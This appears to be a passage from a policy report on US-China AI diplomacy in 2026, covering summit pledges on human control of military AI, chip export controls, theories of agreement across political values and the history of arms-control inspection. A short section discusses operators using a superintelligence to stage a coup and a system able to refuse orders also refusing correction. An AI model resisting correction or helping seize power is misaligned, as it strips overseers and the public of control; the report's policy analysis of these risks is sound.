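Xi again called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He called it "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

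Trump was more open to an understanding with China alone. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails". Some outlets reported this as an agreement, including BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). But the phrase comes from the interview, in which Trump also said that "we didn't get into the definition". China's Foreign Ministry said that Trump had called for cooperation on super intelligence, but it described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

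According to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, Trump told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but that he would not accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A moratorium on frontier AI could easily destroy that much value.

The most concrete result emerged a day after the summit, when Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". This covers much more than the 2024 Lima promise about nuclear weapons, but the evidence for it is weaker. Both governments put the Lima promise in writing, while VOA found no mention of the Shenzhen agreement in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported on 28 November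 that neither government had explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

Bessent's two sentences also describe different rules. Requiring humans to take part in any military decision would forbid a drone to choose its own target. If the rule applies only to major actions, it might forbid an AI system to start a war but permit almost everything else. The narrower version looks more likely, because neither country plans to do without autonomous weapons. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose title is now Secretary of War, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents. He warned that, without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. A human would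 still be "involved", but perhaps only for the few seconds it takes to approve the decision.

### What the promises cost

Most of these results belong on the lower rungs of the ladder of agreements.

| Result | Place on the ladder | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Below the first rung | A signature |
| Human control of nuclear weapons, 2024 | Ban on one use | Nothing new for the United States, a small diplomatic concession for China |
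| Incident channel, September 2026 | Hotline | Very little until one side has something embarrassing to report |
| AI dialogue, 2026 | Could become an exchange of testing methods | Officials' time |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Ban on some uses | Nothing until the two sides define a "major" action |

Neither government has accepted a limit on training, let alone a moratorium. This is not enough evidence to conclude that neither believes in the danger. An action is good evidence of a belief only if governments that hold the belief are much more likely to take it than governments that don't.

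As a hypothetical example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a government believes AI threatens its survival. A government that believes this would agree to a hotline 95 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would agree 90 percent of the time because a hotline commits it to little. If the government agrees, the observer should raise the 50 percent estimate only to 51 percent. Now suppose that a government that believes in the danger would accept verified limits on training 30 percent of the time, and one that doesn't would accept them 2 percent of the time. Acceptance would raise the estimate from 50 to 94 percent, but refusal would lower it only to 42 percent. Refusal is weaker evidence because a government that believes in the danger may still refuse if it expects its rival to cheat.

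With these numbers, the hotline is almost no evidence that the governments hold this belief, and the lack of limits is only modest evidence that they don't. Their reasons for refusing to slow down are more informative.

### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump has given different reasons at different times. In September he told a conference in Los Angeles by phone that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. In November he told CBS's *60 Minutes* that the risks were manageable and that he didn't mind guardrails but opposed regulations that would leave the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He also claimed that China had no guardrails, although it has required companies to submit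 public chatbots for security assessment since 2023. China doesn't cap how powerful a system companies may train.

If Trump thinks the danger is a hoax, the third premise doesn't hold for him, and only new evidence could change that. Bessent accepts that the two countries share risks, but he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. He sees staying ahead as necessary for survival and also as a safety measure, arguing that American laboratories need to remain at the frontier to defend the country against cyberattacks that use Chinese models. He might still accept a joint pause, but he would be hard to reassure.

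China's leaders talk about the danger more readily than Trump does, and Xi raised human control at both the September and November summits. But they present safety alongside development. Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson who announced the dialogue in May, said the two countries should "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". When American technology executives called for a slower pace in September, the ministry dismissed the idea as "fear-mongering".

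Each government suspected that the call for restraint was a trick to help the other. Trump called fears of extinction a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, while China's leadership and state-backed media thought the warnings were meant to help the United States, according to ChinaTechNews.com. China's suspicion had some basis, since Dario Amodei, the Anthropic chief executive who led the call, wanted the two countries to cooperate but also to prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators had also suggested that Washington sought the September talks because it feared losing the race.

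These accusations suggest that both sides think in terms of relative gains, but they fit poorly with the idea that a country that is behind will exaggerate the danger. China could have done that in September, when prominent Americans were asking for a slower pace, but its Foreign Ministry ridiculed them. Perhaps Beijing expected a slowdown to keep China in second place, or perhaps it was unwilling to risk the economic growth.

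Domestic politics could still change the American government's position. Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Trump said afterwards that he was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence, though her party may not share her position.

### Chips

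While the presidents promised to cooperate, the United States continued to restrict China's access to the chips used to train and run AI systems. The most advanced Nvidia chip that China may buy is the H200, which requires a licence. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power from more advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the National Security Council and the Treasury Department had directed and written the rules. Bessent runs the Treasury and also leads the dialogue with China.

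Export controls are better evidence of what Washington wants than any of its joint statements, because the United States accepts harm to itself in order to slow China down. American companies lose sales, and China can retaliate by withholding minerals that American industry needs. China has already banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States once, and its suspension of that ban was due to expire in late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The United States has not accepted comparable harm to slow itself down.

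This casts doubt on the fourth premise, but it doesn't prove that the United States would refuse a joint pause. A government that sincerely feared AI might also restrict chips while it waited for an agreement. The United States also hasn't put primacy above every other goal, since it could have banned the H200 as well.

The controls also weaken the dialogue. Chinese officials hear Americans speak of shared risks but can see Washington working to keep China behind, so they may doubt that a safety agreement would be fair. The negotiators have avoided the subject. American officials said that export controls were not on the agenda when they discussed AI in September, and China's account of the Shenzhen meeting didn't mention them. Leaving the controls out makes a hotline easier to arrange, but limits on training would be hard to negotiate without discussing chips.

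### First steps, or a substitute

Small agreements may build the habits and institutions that larger ones will need. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that some analysts saw no major breakthrough in September but valued the working groups, which could stop disputes from escalating. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren call for a permanent dialogue modelled partly on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two countries' armed forces discuss safety at sea. They argue that such talks can last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

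The maritime talks have lasted since 1998 despite periods of bad relations between the two countries, but they have not led to limits on either navy. China cancelled them in August 2022, after the Speaker of the House of Representatives, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If AI talks follow the same course, they will help prevent accidents but may be unavailable in the crises when they matter most.

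Some supporters of the dialogue don't want it to lead to limits. MacCarthy and Schonander think it should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid the style of arms control. A Chinese expert whose views are summarised in AI Safety in China would also keep it narrow, though she would include loss of control of autonomous systems and red lines for AI in nuclear command. She insists on reciprocity and says China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules the United States wrote alone.

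A more pessimistic reading is that the talks let both governments look responsible while they continue to race. A president who can point to a hotline may feel less pressure to accept more demanding commitments. The 2024 Geneva talks also began with serious discussion of risks, and then stopped. Analysts at Tsinghua CISS, a centre for security studies in Beijing, warn that strategic competition could overshadow the new dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

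Both readings fit what has happened so far, because a government would probably begin the same way whether or not it meant to go further. The two governments' behaviour after the opening ceremonies should be more revealing. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the Tsinghua centre, told The Straits Times that the test was whether the leaders' agreements became working arrangements. For AI, this might mean a published list of incidents that each side must report, or an actual warning from one government about a failure in its own country.

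The two presidents are expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. By then, China may have retaliated over the new chip rules. If a dialogue continued through such a dispute, it would be stronger evidence than another joint statement, because both governments would have had a good excuse to end it.

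## Do differing political values prevent agreement?

In September 2026, American and Chinese officials settled on nearly the same wording for their AI dialogue, although the American government answers to voters and the Chinese government to a ruling party that allows no opposition. Supporters of an AI treaty hope for more such agreement. They argue that the two states can accept the same rule for different reasons, without agreeing on how to govern people. This argument is much stronger for some rules than for others.

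### The same rule for different reasons

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people in a legal dispute often agree on the result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about an abstraction, they turn to something more specific. Two judges might both fine a factory for poisoning a river, one because she values nature and the other because he wants to protect the fishermen's income, without having to decide whose reason is better.

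People can also agree on an abstract phrase, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it covers. Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, considers such phrases crucial to writing constitutions. They are less useful in a treaty between rivals. If two states promise that AI will be safe, neither knows what the other has promised. A promise not to train any system with more than a stated amount of computing power avoids this problem.

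Stix and Maas (2021) applied Sunstein's idea to AI in *Bridging the Gap*. They wanted researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, to work with those who worry about far more powerful future systems. Both groups might support limits on military AI, for example. Stix and Maas think such agreements suit urgent problems when the underlying dispute is unlikely to be settled soon. Rival governments are a harder case because, unlike researchers working with colleagues, they could gain by secretly breaking a deal.

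Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements can go wrong. Careless drafters may produce a vague principle that hides the disagreement without changing what anyone does. A quick deal may cut short a discussion that would have led to a better deal. The agreement may also be brittle, because nobody has examined its limits. Suppose that one state accepts a ceiling on training because it fears losing control of AI, and another accepts it to gain time to catch up. The first state would lose its reason to keep the ceiling after a breakthrough in safety research, the second would lose its reason once it caught up, and neither would expect the other to leave.

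The philosopher John Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, asked how a democracy can be stable when its citizens hold incompatible religions and philosophies. He answered that they can all endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. One citizen supports freedom of worship because her faith teaches toleration, and another because he values personal autonomy. Both think the principle is right, so both would keep supporting it even if their own side became strong enough to abandon it.

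Supporters of AI cooperation have borrowed Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, but he did not think it described treaties. A treaty between rival states was his typical example of a weaker arrangement, a *modus vivendi*, which each side honors only while doing so serves its interests. He compared it to toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Both believed that a ruler should suppress heresy, so toleration would last only until one of them became dominant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the principles in an overlapping consensus also come from a democracy's public political culture, including its constitution and historic court decisions. The United States and China do not share such a culture.

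An AI treaty would therefore probably be a *modus vivendi*, but some last longer than others. Rawls's test is whether each side would still support the rule if that side became dominant. A ban on systems that nobody can control does fairly well on this test, because a dominant state is no safer from its own runaway AI than a weak one. A rule that appeals to a state mainly because it holds back a rival would lose that state's support as soon as the state pulled ahead. Even the ban could collapse if one government believed it had learned to control superintelligence.

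### Misunderstandings and real disagreements

The differences in values between China and the West may be smaller than they seem. In *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance*, ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues (2020) argue that misunderstandings play a larger role in undermining trust, relative to fundamental disagreements, than people often suppose. They drew partly on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan.

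Westerners often assume that China cares little about privacy, but in November 2019 China's Ministry of Public Security banned 100 apps that failed to meet its standards for personal data. Chinese observers tend to treat the United States as typical of the West, although European privacy rules differ considerably from American ones. Many Westerners also believed that China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score, when it was actually several separate schemes. Widely reported American figures for Chinese public spending on AI research may have been wrong by a factor of ten.

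ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that there are other barriers. Countries disagree about the relationship between the individual, society and the state, and about how closely civilian companies should work with the armed forces. Decades of political tension are another barrier, and some officials have made that tension worse. In 2019 Kiron Skinner, the State Department's director of policy planning, described competition with China as "a fight with a really different civilization".

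Better information would help most where a false belief makes a government hurry. An American official who thinks China is spending ten times what it actually spends will see less room to slow down. But correcting mistakes about privacy or social credit would do little for a treaty on superintelligence. Accurate information can also reduce trust, as it might if an official learned exactly how Chinese AI companies work with the army.

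ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also suggest that states may find it easier to agree on harms to avoid, because every culture values safety and security. The debate over autonomous weapons suggests that political values don't fully determine a state's position. By 2018, 28 countries supported a ban, while the United States, Britain, France, Israel and Russia opposed one. China favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield but not on developing or producing them. The four democracies probably sided with Russia because all five countries' armed forces expected to benefit from the weapons.

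The historical precedents for agreement without shared values vary in quality. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues mention the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Stix and Maas mention the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the Soviet Union abstained when the United Nations adopted it in 1948. A better precedent is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences without first settling their dispute over capitalism and communism. Stix and Maas credit a group of experts with preparing the way for the treaty by agreeing on concrete policy goals and keeping in touch with Soviet scientists.

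### How Chinese and Western rules compare

The stated views of the United States and China on AI have a lot in common. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Clare and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents from governments and companies in their original languages. It found strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, and support for giving many groups a say in governance.

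This is weak evidence that the two governments could agree on a treaty. Almost any company will say that it wants reliable products, and governments can mean different things by the same word. For example, the Beijing AI Principles of 2019 call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights", but few Americans would say that the Chinese government respects these.

European and Chinese officials also list some of the same specific dangers from AI. Under a European Union code of practice from July 2025, developers of the most powerful models assess whether their systems could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and whether people could lose control of them. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published that September, covers both dangers. The framework is guidance and the code is voluntary, so neither proves that a government would stop a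 profitable project.

American and Chinese AI rules differ more in method. According to The Daily Jagran (2026), the United States generally relies on voluntary commitments and on scrutiny after companies release their products, while China uses national plans, strict rules on content and algorithms, and censorship. Both governments also make political demands. China's 2023 rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

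The two presidents also disagree about who should shape AI. Trump rejects global regulation, while Xi said in July 2026 that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Xi has promoted open-source AI and offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. His support for open-source AI could be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than communism, because no government can recall a dangerous model once people around the world have downloaded it.

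### Three hard cases

How much values matter depends on what the states are trying to do together.

| Agreement | What the parties must agree on | What they can leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on building superintelligence | What counts as superintelligence, and that nobody should build it for now | What AI is for and whose orders it should follow |
| Common testing standard | Which behaviour is dangerous, how to measure it and how much risk to accept | How each country governs its AI companies |
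| Joint project to build superintelligence | What the system should do and whom it should obey | Very little |

A ban requires the least agreement because the parties don't have to decide what superintelligence would do. Communists, liberals and clergy could all support one. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would make new decisions by consensus, and a technical body would maintain and clarify the limits on AI. If the two countries fell out over human rights, they might struggle to agree on anything new, but the limits already in the treaty would still apply.

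Differing values still have some effect here. The draft covers research as well as development, and limits on research would cause more trouble in a country whose courts protect publishing as free speech. The word "premature" in the title also postpones a dispute over who should build superintelligence and for whom, which will have to be settled if the ban ends once people know how to build it safely.

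A common testing standard requires more agreement. Rawls argued that people who agree on principles haven't agreed on anything until they also agree on how to judge evidence. He proposed that they rely on common sense and undisputed science. A test of whether a model can help someone make nerve gas comes close to meeting that condition, but a test of honesty doesn't. For example, a Chinese censor would approve of a chatbot that refused to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, but the chatbot would fail most American tests of honesty.

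Washington and Beijing often disagree about which AI answers are false or biased, so they would struggle to begin with tests for such answers, even though these tests reveal few secrets. Tests for weapons knowledge are less political but reveal more secrets. Even a purely technical test needs a pass mark, and a government that depends on AI for economic growth may tolerate more risk than one that doesn't.

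Governments that built AI together would still have to deal with their differences in values. Katzke and Futerman note that some researchers have proposed a single international project as a way to end the race. If the United States and China built a superintelligence together and trained it to act only when both governments agreed, it would do nothing about the questions that divide them, and each government would be tempted to seek private access. If they trained it to follow fixed principles instead, they would first have to write those principles. They would have to decide whether it should help the Chinese police find dissidents or help Taiwan defend itself, and refusing to help would also favour one side.

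Rawls agreed with Immanuel Kant that a world government would either be an oppressive autocracy or be constantly troubled by civil war. A jointly owned superintelligence could give its owners power comparable to a world government's, which is a reason to expect similar trouble. The failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, is also discouraging. Rivals could run a joint laboratory more easily if it built limited tools, such as systems for designing medicines, because they already agree that cures are good.

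### Which humans?

Both governments say they want humans to control AI, at least in military decisions. They can easily agree on this abstract phrase because the alternative is control by machines. Officials can endorse the phrase without saying which humans would have control.

Chinese and American officials would probably disagree about who should control the military. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, while America's answer to an elected president and must follow laws passed by Congress. This difference hardly matters for a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because each country can decide which people those are, and the other is safer as long as no machine can start a war.

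Who controls an AI system matters much more if the system is superintelligent. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of such a system, who might work for a company or a security agency, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country and could use the system to carry out a coup. Nearly everyone would then have lost control of their government, even though the system was completely under human control.

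Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence should put moral or constitutional principles above its operators' instructions, much as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. Many Americans would find this reassuring, but a Chinese official might wonder whether the system would disobey the Party. Some safety researchers would worry that a system able to refuse orders might also refuse correction. Because "human control" covers all of these positions, the phrase works in a summit statement but is too vague for a treaty.

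### If defeat would end a way of life

Differing values could also make rivals more afraid of each other. In a 2024 essay that Katzke and Futerman quote, Dario Amodei called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and wrote of an "eternal 1991". Many Americans remember 1991 as the year they won the Cold War. But a permanent 1991 would sound to Chinese leaders like a threat to their state, because the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year and the Soviet Union broke apart. Americans who imagine a world run from Beijing have a similar fear.

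If each side considers defeat as bad as extinction, a shared danger may not stop them from racing. Governments at war rarely prefer defeat to a risk of extinction, but the physicist Arthur Compton did. During the Second World War, scientists considered whether the first atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and Compton later said that it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance.

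The effect of the fear of losing depends on the form restraint takes. A lasting ban has no winner, so this fear only makes being deceived worse, as in the simple model from the LessWrong post. That is a reason to demand better verification rather than reject the ban.

Unlike a lasting ban, a temporary pause still ends with a winner. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the loser gets nothing at worst, but their formula also works if losing is as bad as a safe win is good. That might be the case for a state that expects to lose its way of life. Equal rivals should then answer a pause with a pause only if a catastrophe is at least 4.2 times as bad as a safe win is good, up from 1.6 times, with the other numbers unchanged. Hostility between political systems therefore undermines a temporary pause more than a lasting ban.

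Ambition threatens a lasting ban more than fear does. A government has more to gain from winning if it expects its victory to spread freedom, or socialism, across the world. If this sense of mission tripled the value of winning in the LessWrong example, the risk needed to make a mutual ban stable would rise from 10 to 25 percent.

Katzke and Futerman reply that victory might not preserve the winner's way of life. A country in a race would have to build superintelligence quickly and secretly, without consulting the public. Even if its developers kept control of the system, democratic institutions might be unable to restrain them, and the best remaining hope could be an enlightened despot. This argument should make victory less attractive to anyone who wants to win for the sake of democracy. It may be less persuasive to China's leadership, because a leader who already rules without elections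 could see concentrated power as a benefit, though he would still have to trust the engineers and generals who ran the system.

A leading state could also try to make defeat less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models a state that may soon gain a decisive advantage and wants to show that it wouldn't use this advantage to violate its rival's sovereignty. The rival might otherwise start a preventive war. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a war would do the rival 20 units of harm and certainly prevent its domination, which would do 50. The rival should attack if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40 percent. If domination would also destroy its political system, raising the harm to 100, the threshold would fall to 20 percent.

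A promise by American leaders to leave China's political system alone, or by Chinese leaders to leave democracy alone, might not reassure the other side. Such promises are easy to make, and a state with a decisive advantage might face no consequences for breaking them. In the paper's model, a state's gain from exploiting its advantage depends partly on the signal it sent earlier. A state could therefore send a useful signal by making exploitation less rewarding, for example by giving other countries some control over the computers it would need.

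### Do democracies keep their promises better?

Americans may doubt that an autocracy would honour a treaty. Studies of military alliances disagree about whether democracies keep their commitments more reliably. Brett Ashley Leeds found in 2003 that non-democracies were more likely to violate their alliance commitments. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch argued in 2004 that democracies were the less reliable allies, partly because changes of government bring in people with different priorities. Neither result applies directly to arms control, because allies, unlike rivals, usually want each other to be strong.

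Arms control offers too few cases for good statistics, but authoritarian and democratic governments have been unreliable partners in different ways. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then secretly ran a huge germ weapons programme. It also built a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that violated the ABM Treaty, and admitted the violation in 1989. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 after giving notice. In 2018 it abandoned the nuclear deal with Iran, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. A free press makes it harder for a democracy to hide a large violation, but elections make it easier for new leaders to reverse their predecessors' policies.

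Democracies can also find it harder to join treaties, because the legislature may reject a treaty that the president has signed, as the US Senate did with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. But China, whose legislature doesn't defy its leaders, hasn't ratified that treaty either, though both countries signed it in 1996.

The type of government also can't explain why the Soviet Union cheated on some agreements and kept others. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, it destroyed 1,846 missiles while American inspectors watched. It violated the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspectors. The Soviet Union was a one-party state when it signed both treaties, so an American who doubts that China would keep an agreement has more reason to ask what inspectors could see than whether China holds elections.

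## Do strategic cultures decide how much inspection a state accepts?

Soviet resistance to inspection was less fixed than it looked. For decades Moscow would not let foreigners inspect its armed forces, and many Americans blamed a national obsession with secrecy. But it accepted inspections in 1986, less than eighteen months after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Some now say China has the same obsession. If such habits are fixed, a treaty that relies on inspectors visiting Chinese data centres has little chance, however much China's leaders fear AI.

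### Culture as a cause

Scholars call a state's lasting beliefs and habits about force, secrecy and security its strategic culture. Jack Snyder introduced the idea in *The Soviet Strategic Culture* (1977) to explain a flaw in American nuclear planning. American planners hoped that both sides would keep a nuclear war limited by sparing some targets. Snyder argued that such restraint conflicted with deeply rooted Soviet beliefs, so Soviet leaders might not show it. He added that the evidence about Soviet thinking was ambiguous, that such beliefs could change slowly, and that the pressures of a crisis might matter as well as doctrine.

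Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard, complains in *Caveat Emptor* (2023) that early research on strategic culture used culture to explain everything, which made the theory impossible to disprove and encouraged stereotypes. For example, the claim that the Soviet Union refused inspections because its culture was secretive is circular if the refusal is the only evidence that its culture was secretive. Johnston wants researchers to test culture against other possible causes, such as a rival's actions or a leader's personality.

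Colin Gray (1999), in *Strategic culture as context*, replied on behalf of the early writers. He thinks it is wrong to separate a state's ideas from its behaviour, because the people who make strategy grew up in a culture and everything they do bears some trace of it. He compares Johnston to a doctor who treats body and mind as if they were unrelated. Gray admits that he and others were sometimes careless about what caused what. He now presents culture as a context that helps outsiders understand behaviour, rather than a cause that predicts it.

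Gray may well be right about how strategists think, but a negotiator needs to know whether a government that refuses inspectors today might accept them later, and only a theory that could turn out to be wrong can help answer that. Gray makes his own view easier to test by saying that culture changes slowly and that anything a state can reshape within a decade should hardly be called culture.

### China's warlike classics

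In a common view, Confucian teaching made China peaceful and defensive, a country that built walls instead of conquering its neighbours. Some Chinese speakers refer to the nation's "peace genes". Johnston's *Cultural Realism* (2020, first published in 1995) tested this view on the Ming dynasty, which ruled from 1368 to 1644 and fought the Mongols for much of that time.

Johnston began with the Seven Military Classics, which include Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and formed the basis of the imperial army's examinations. He worked out the ranking of strategies in the texts, then checked whether Ming officials ranked their options the same way when advising the emperor about the Mongols. Both the texts and the officials tended to treat conflict as a constant fact of life and force as an effective answer to it, and they often favored attack when the state was strong enough. Officials used Confucian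 language mainly to justify decisions they had made on other grounds. Johnston concluded that countries' strategic cultures may differ less than people who study them think.

Parts of his evidence are open to dispute. When the Ming attacked Mongols who were raiding their territory, he counted it as an offensive use of force, though many people would call it defence. He also tended to attribute restraint to military weakness. But the Ming may have kept their armies weak because they disliked war, in which case their restraint did reflect a preference.

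Hui argues in *Confucian Pacifism or Confucian Confusion* that Confucians competed with schools that openly advocated power and self-interest. Describing China through its most pacifist texts is therefore like describing European history through Immanuel Kant's essay on perpetual peace.

Johnston's study is about war, so it can't be used to predict whether Beijing would admit foreigners to a data centre. It does make it harder to claim that the answer can be found in ancient texts. In later work, Johnston describes several strategic cultures within China today. Adherents of one, which draws on Maoism and Leninism, expect constant struggle and fear contamination by foreign ideas. Adherents of another practise ordinary power politics, recognising some shared interests and using both force and institutions to defend sovereignty. Those of a third believe that development can benefit everyone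 and that international institutions can restrain conflict. An official from the first group would probably regard an inspector as a spy, while one from the second might ask what China would get in return.

### Documented attitudes and stereotypes

Strategists often warn against assuming that a rival thinks as they do. Johnston warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a rival thinks completely differently, which he calls "maximum difference imaging", and thinks Americans and Chinese are especially prone to it. Many Americans believe the Chinese excel at deception and long-term planning, while many Chinese believe that Americans seek hegemony and that China is naturally peaceful. These beliefs could ruin an inspection system even if both governments complied with it. An American who expects the Chinese to deceive won't trust a clean report, and a Chinese official who thinks Americans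 want hegemony won't believe that the inspectors came only to inspect.

Some attitudes are better documented, though people exaggerate these too.

| Attitude | Evidence for it | Evidence that complicates it |
|---|---|---|
| American primacy | The Trump administration says it seeks "global AI dominance" | It has also loosened some controls on chip sales to China |
| American confidence in technology | Washington relied on satellites after Moscow refused inspectors | It later put inspectors at a Soviet missile factory |
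| American distrust of multilateral limits | Washington rejected an inspection system for biological weapons in 2001 | It destroyed its chemical weapons under international inspection |
| Chinese secrecy | Beijing doesn't publish the size of its nuclear arsenal | It admits inspectors to chemical plants |
| Chinese concern for sovereignty | Beijing insists on an equal part in writing any rules | It has let neighbours check its troops near shared borders |
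| Chinese priority on development | Officials present AI safety alongside economic growth | Beijing already imposes costly rules on its own AI companies |

The American desire for primacy in AI may be fairly recent. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. But Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, argues that people linked to the United States invented and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing to superintelligence. Technology companies, which stand to gain from it, did much of the lobbying. An attitude that companies spread within a few years could presumably fade as quickly.

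Americans also tend to overestimate how open they are to inspection. Richard Shearer, a US Air Force colonel, noted in *On-Site Inspection for Arms Control* (1985) that most Americans had stopped thinking about inspectors because they assumed Moscow would never agree. He warned that American companies might refuse to expose their trade secrets and that inspections could infringe on personal rights. When the United States rejected the biological weapons inspections in 2001, it cited risks to confidential business information and national security. US law also lets the president refuse a chemical weapons inspection that might threaten national security.

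### How Moscow came to admit inspectors

Soviet leaders said for decades that inspection was a cover for espionage. In 1955 they rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" plan, which would have let each country photograph the other's territory from the air. But they never refused all inspection. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year to police a ban on nuclear tests, but the Americans wanted at least seven, and the talks on a complete ban failed. In 1976 Moscow signed a treaty that would have allowed American observers at some nuclear explosions for civil engineering. As Shearer points out, the Soviet Union also accepted inspection in Antarctica, on the seabed and on the moon, where it had few secrets to protect.

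Shearer attributed the refusals partly to a long-standing Russian fear of foreigners, but more to Soviet leaders' need to control their own people. He thought the leaders kept up a sense of siege to justify shortages and the lack of freedom, and that contact with outsiders threatened to weaken it. In his view, Moscow also had little to gain from inspections because it could already learn a great deal about American forces from congressional hearings and trade magazines. Washington would have learned far more from inspections than Moscow would.

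The Soviet Union had already changed its position on spy satellites quickly when its interests changed. In the early 1960s it condemned them and claimed the right to destroy them. It softened its position once it had useful satellites of its own, and in 1972 it agreed in SALT I not to interfere with American ones.

Even so, Shearer expected progress on inspection to be slow and grudging. A CIA official who sent Shearer's work to the agency's director in August 1985 described the Soviet Union as "neurotic about secrecy and deception". A year later, Soviet negotiators at a 35-nation conference in Stockholm announced they would accept inspections of military activities on Soviet soil. A Western diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* said this could have "heavy implications" for other disarmament talks.

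The Los Angeles Times' *Europe Security Pact Approved* describes the agreement they reached that September. States had to give 42 days' notice of manoeuvres involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to admit observers when more than 17,000 troops took part. A state that suspected another of hiding a build-up could demand an inspection from the air, and the other state had to supply an aircraft within 12 hours. No country had to accept more than three such inspections a year. The rules applied to Soviet territory as far east as the Ural Mountains, and they let foreigners watch soldiers but not enter weapons factories.

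The INF Treaty of December 1987, which banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, went much further. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019) describes how inspectors checked each side's initial declaration of its missiles, watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. The treaty allowed 20 short-notice visits a year at first, and fewer later.

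Inspectors also lived beside one missile factory in each country and monitored what left it. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a slightly larger missile that the treaty permitted. According to The Moscow Times (2012), the Americans had to make sure nobody was hiding an SS-20 inside an SS-25.

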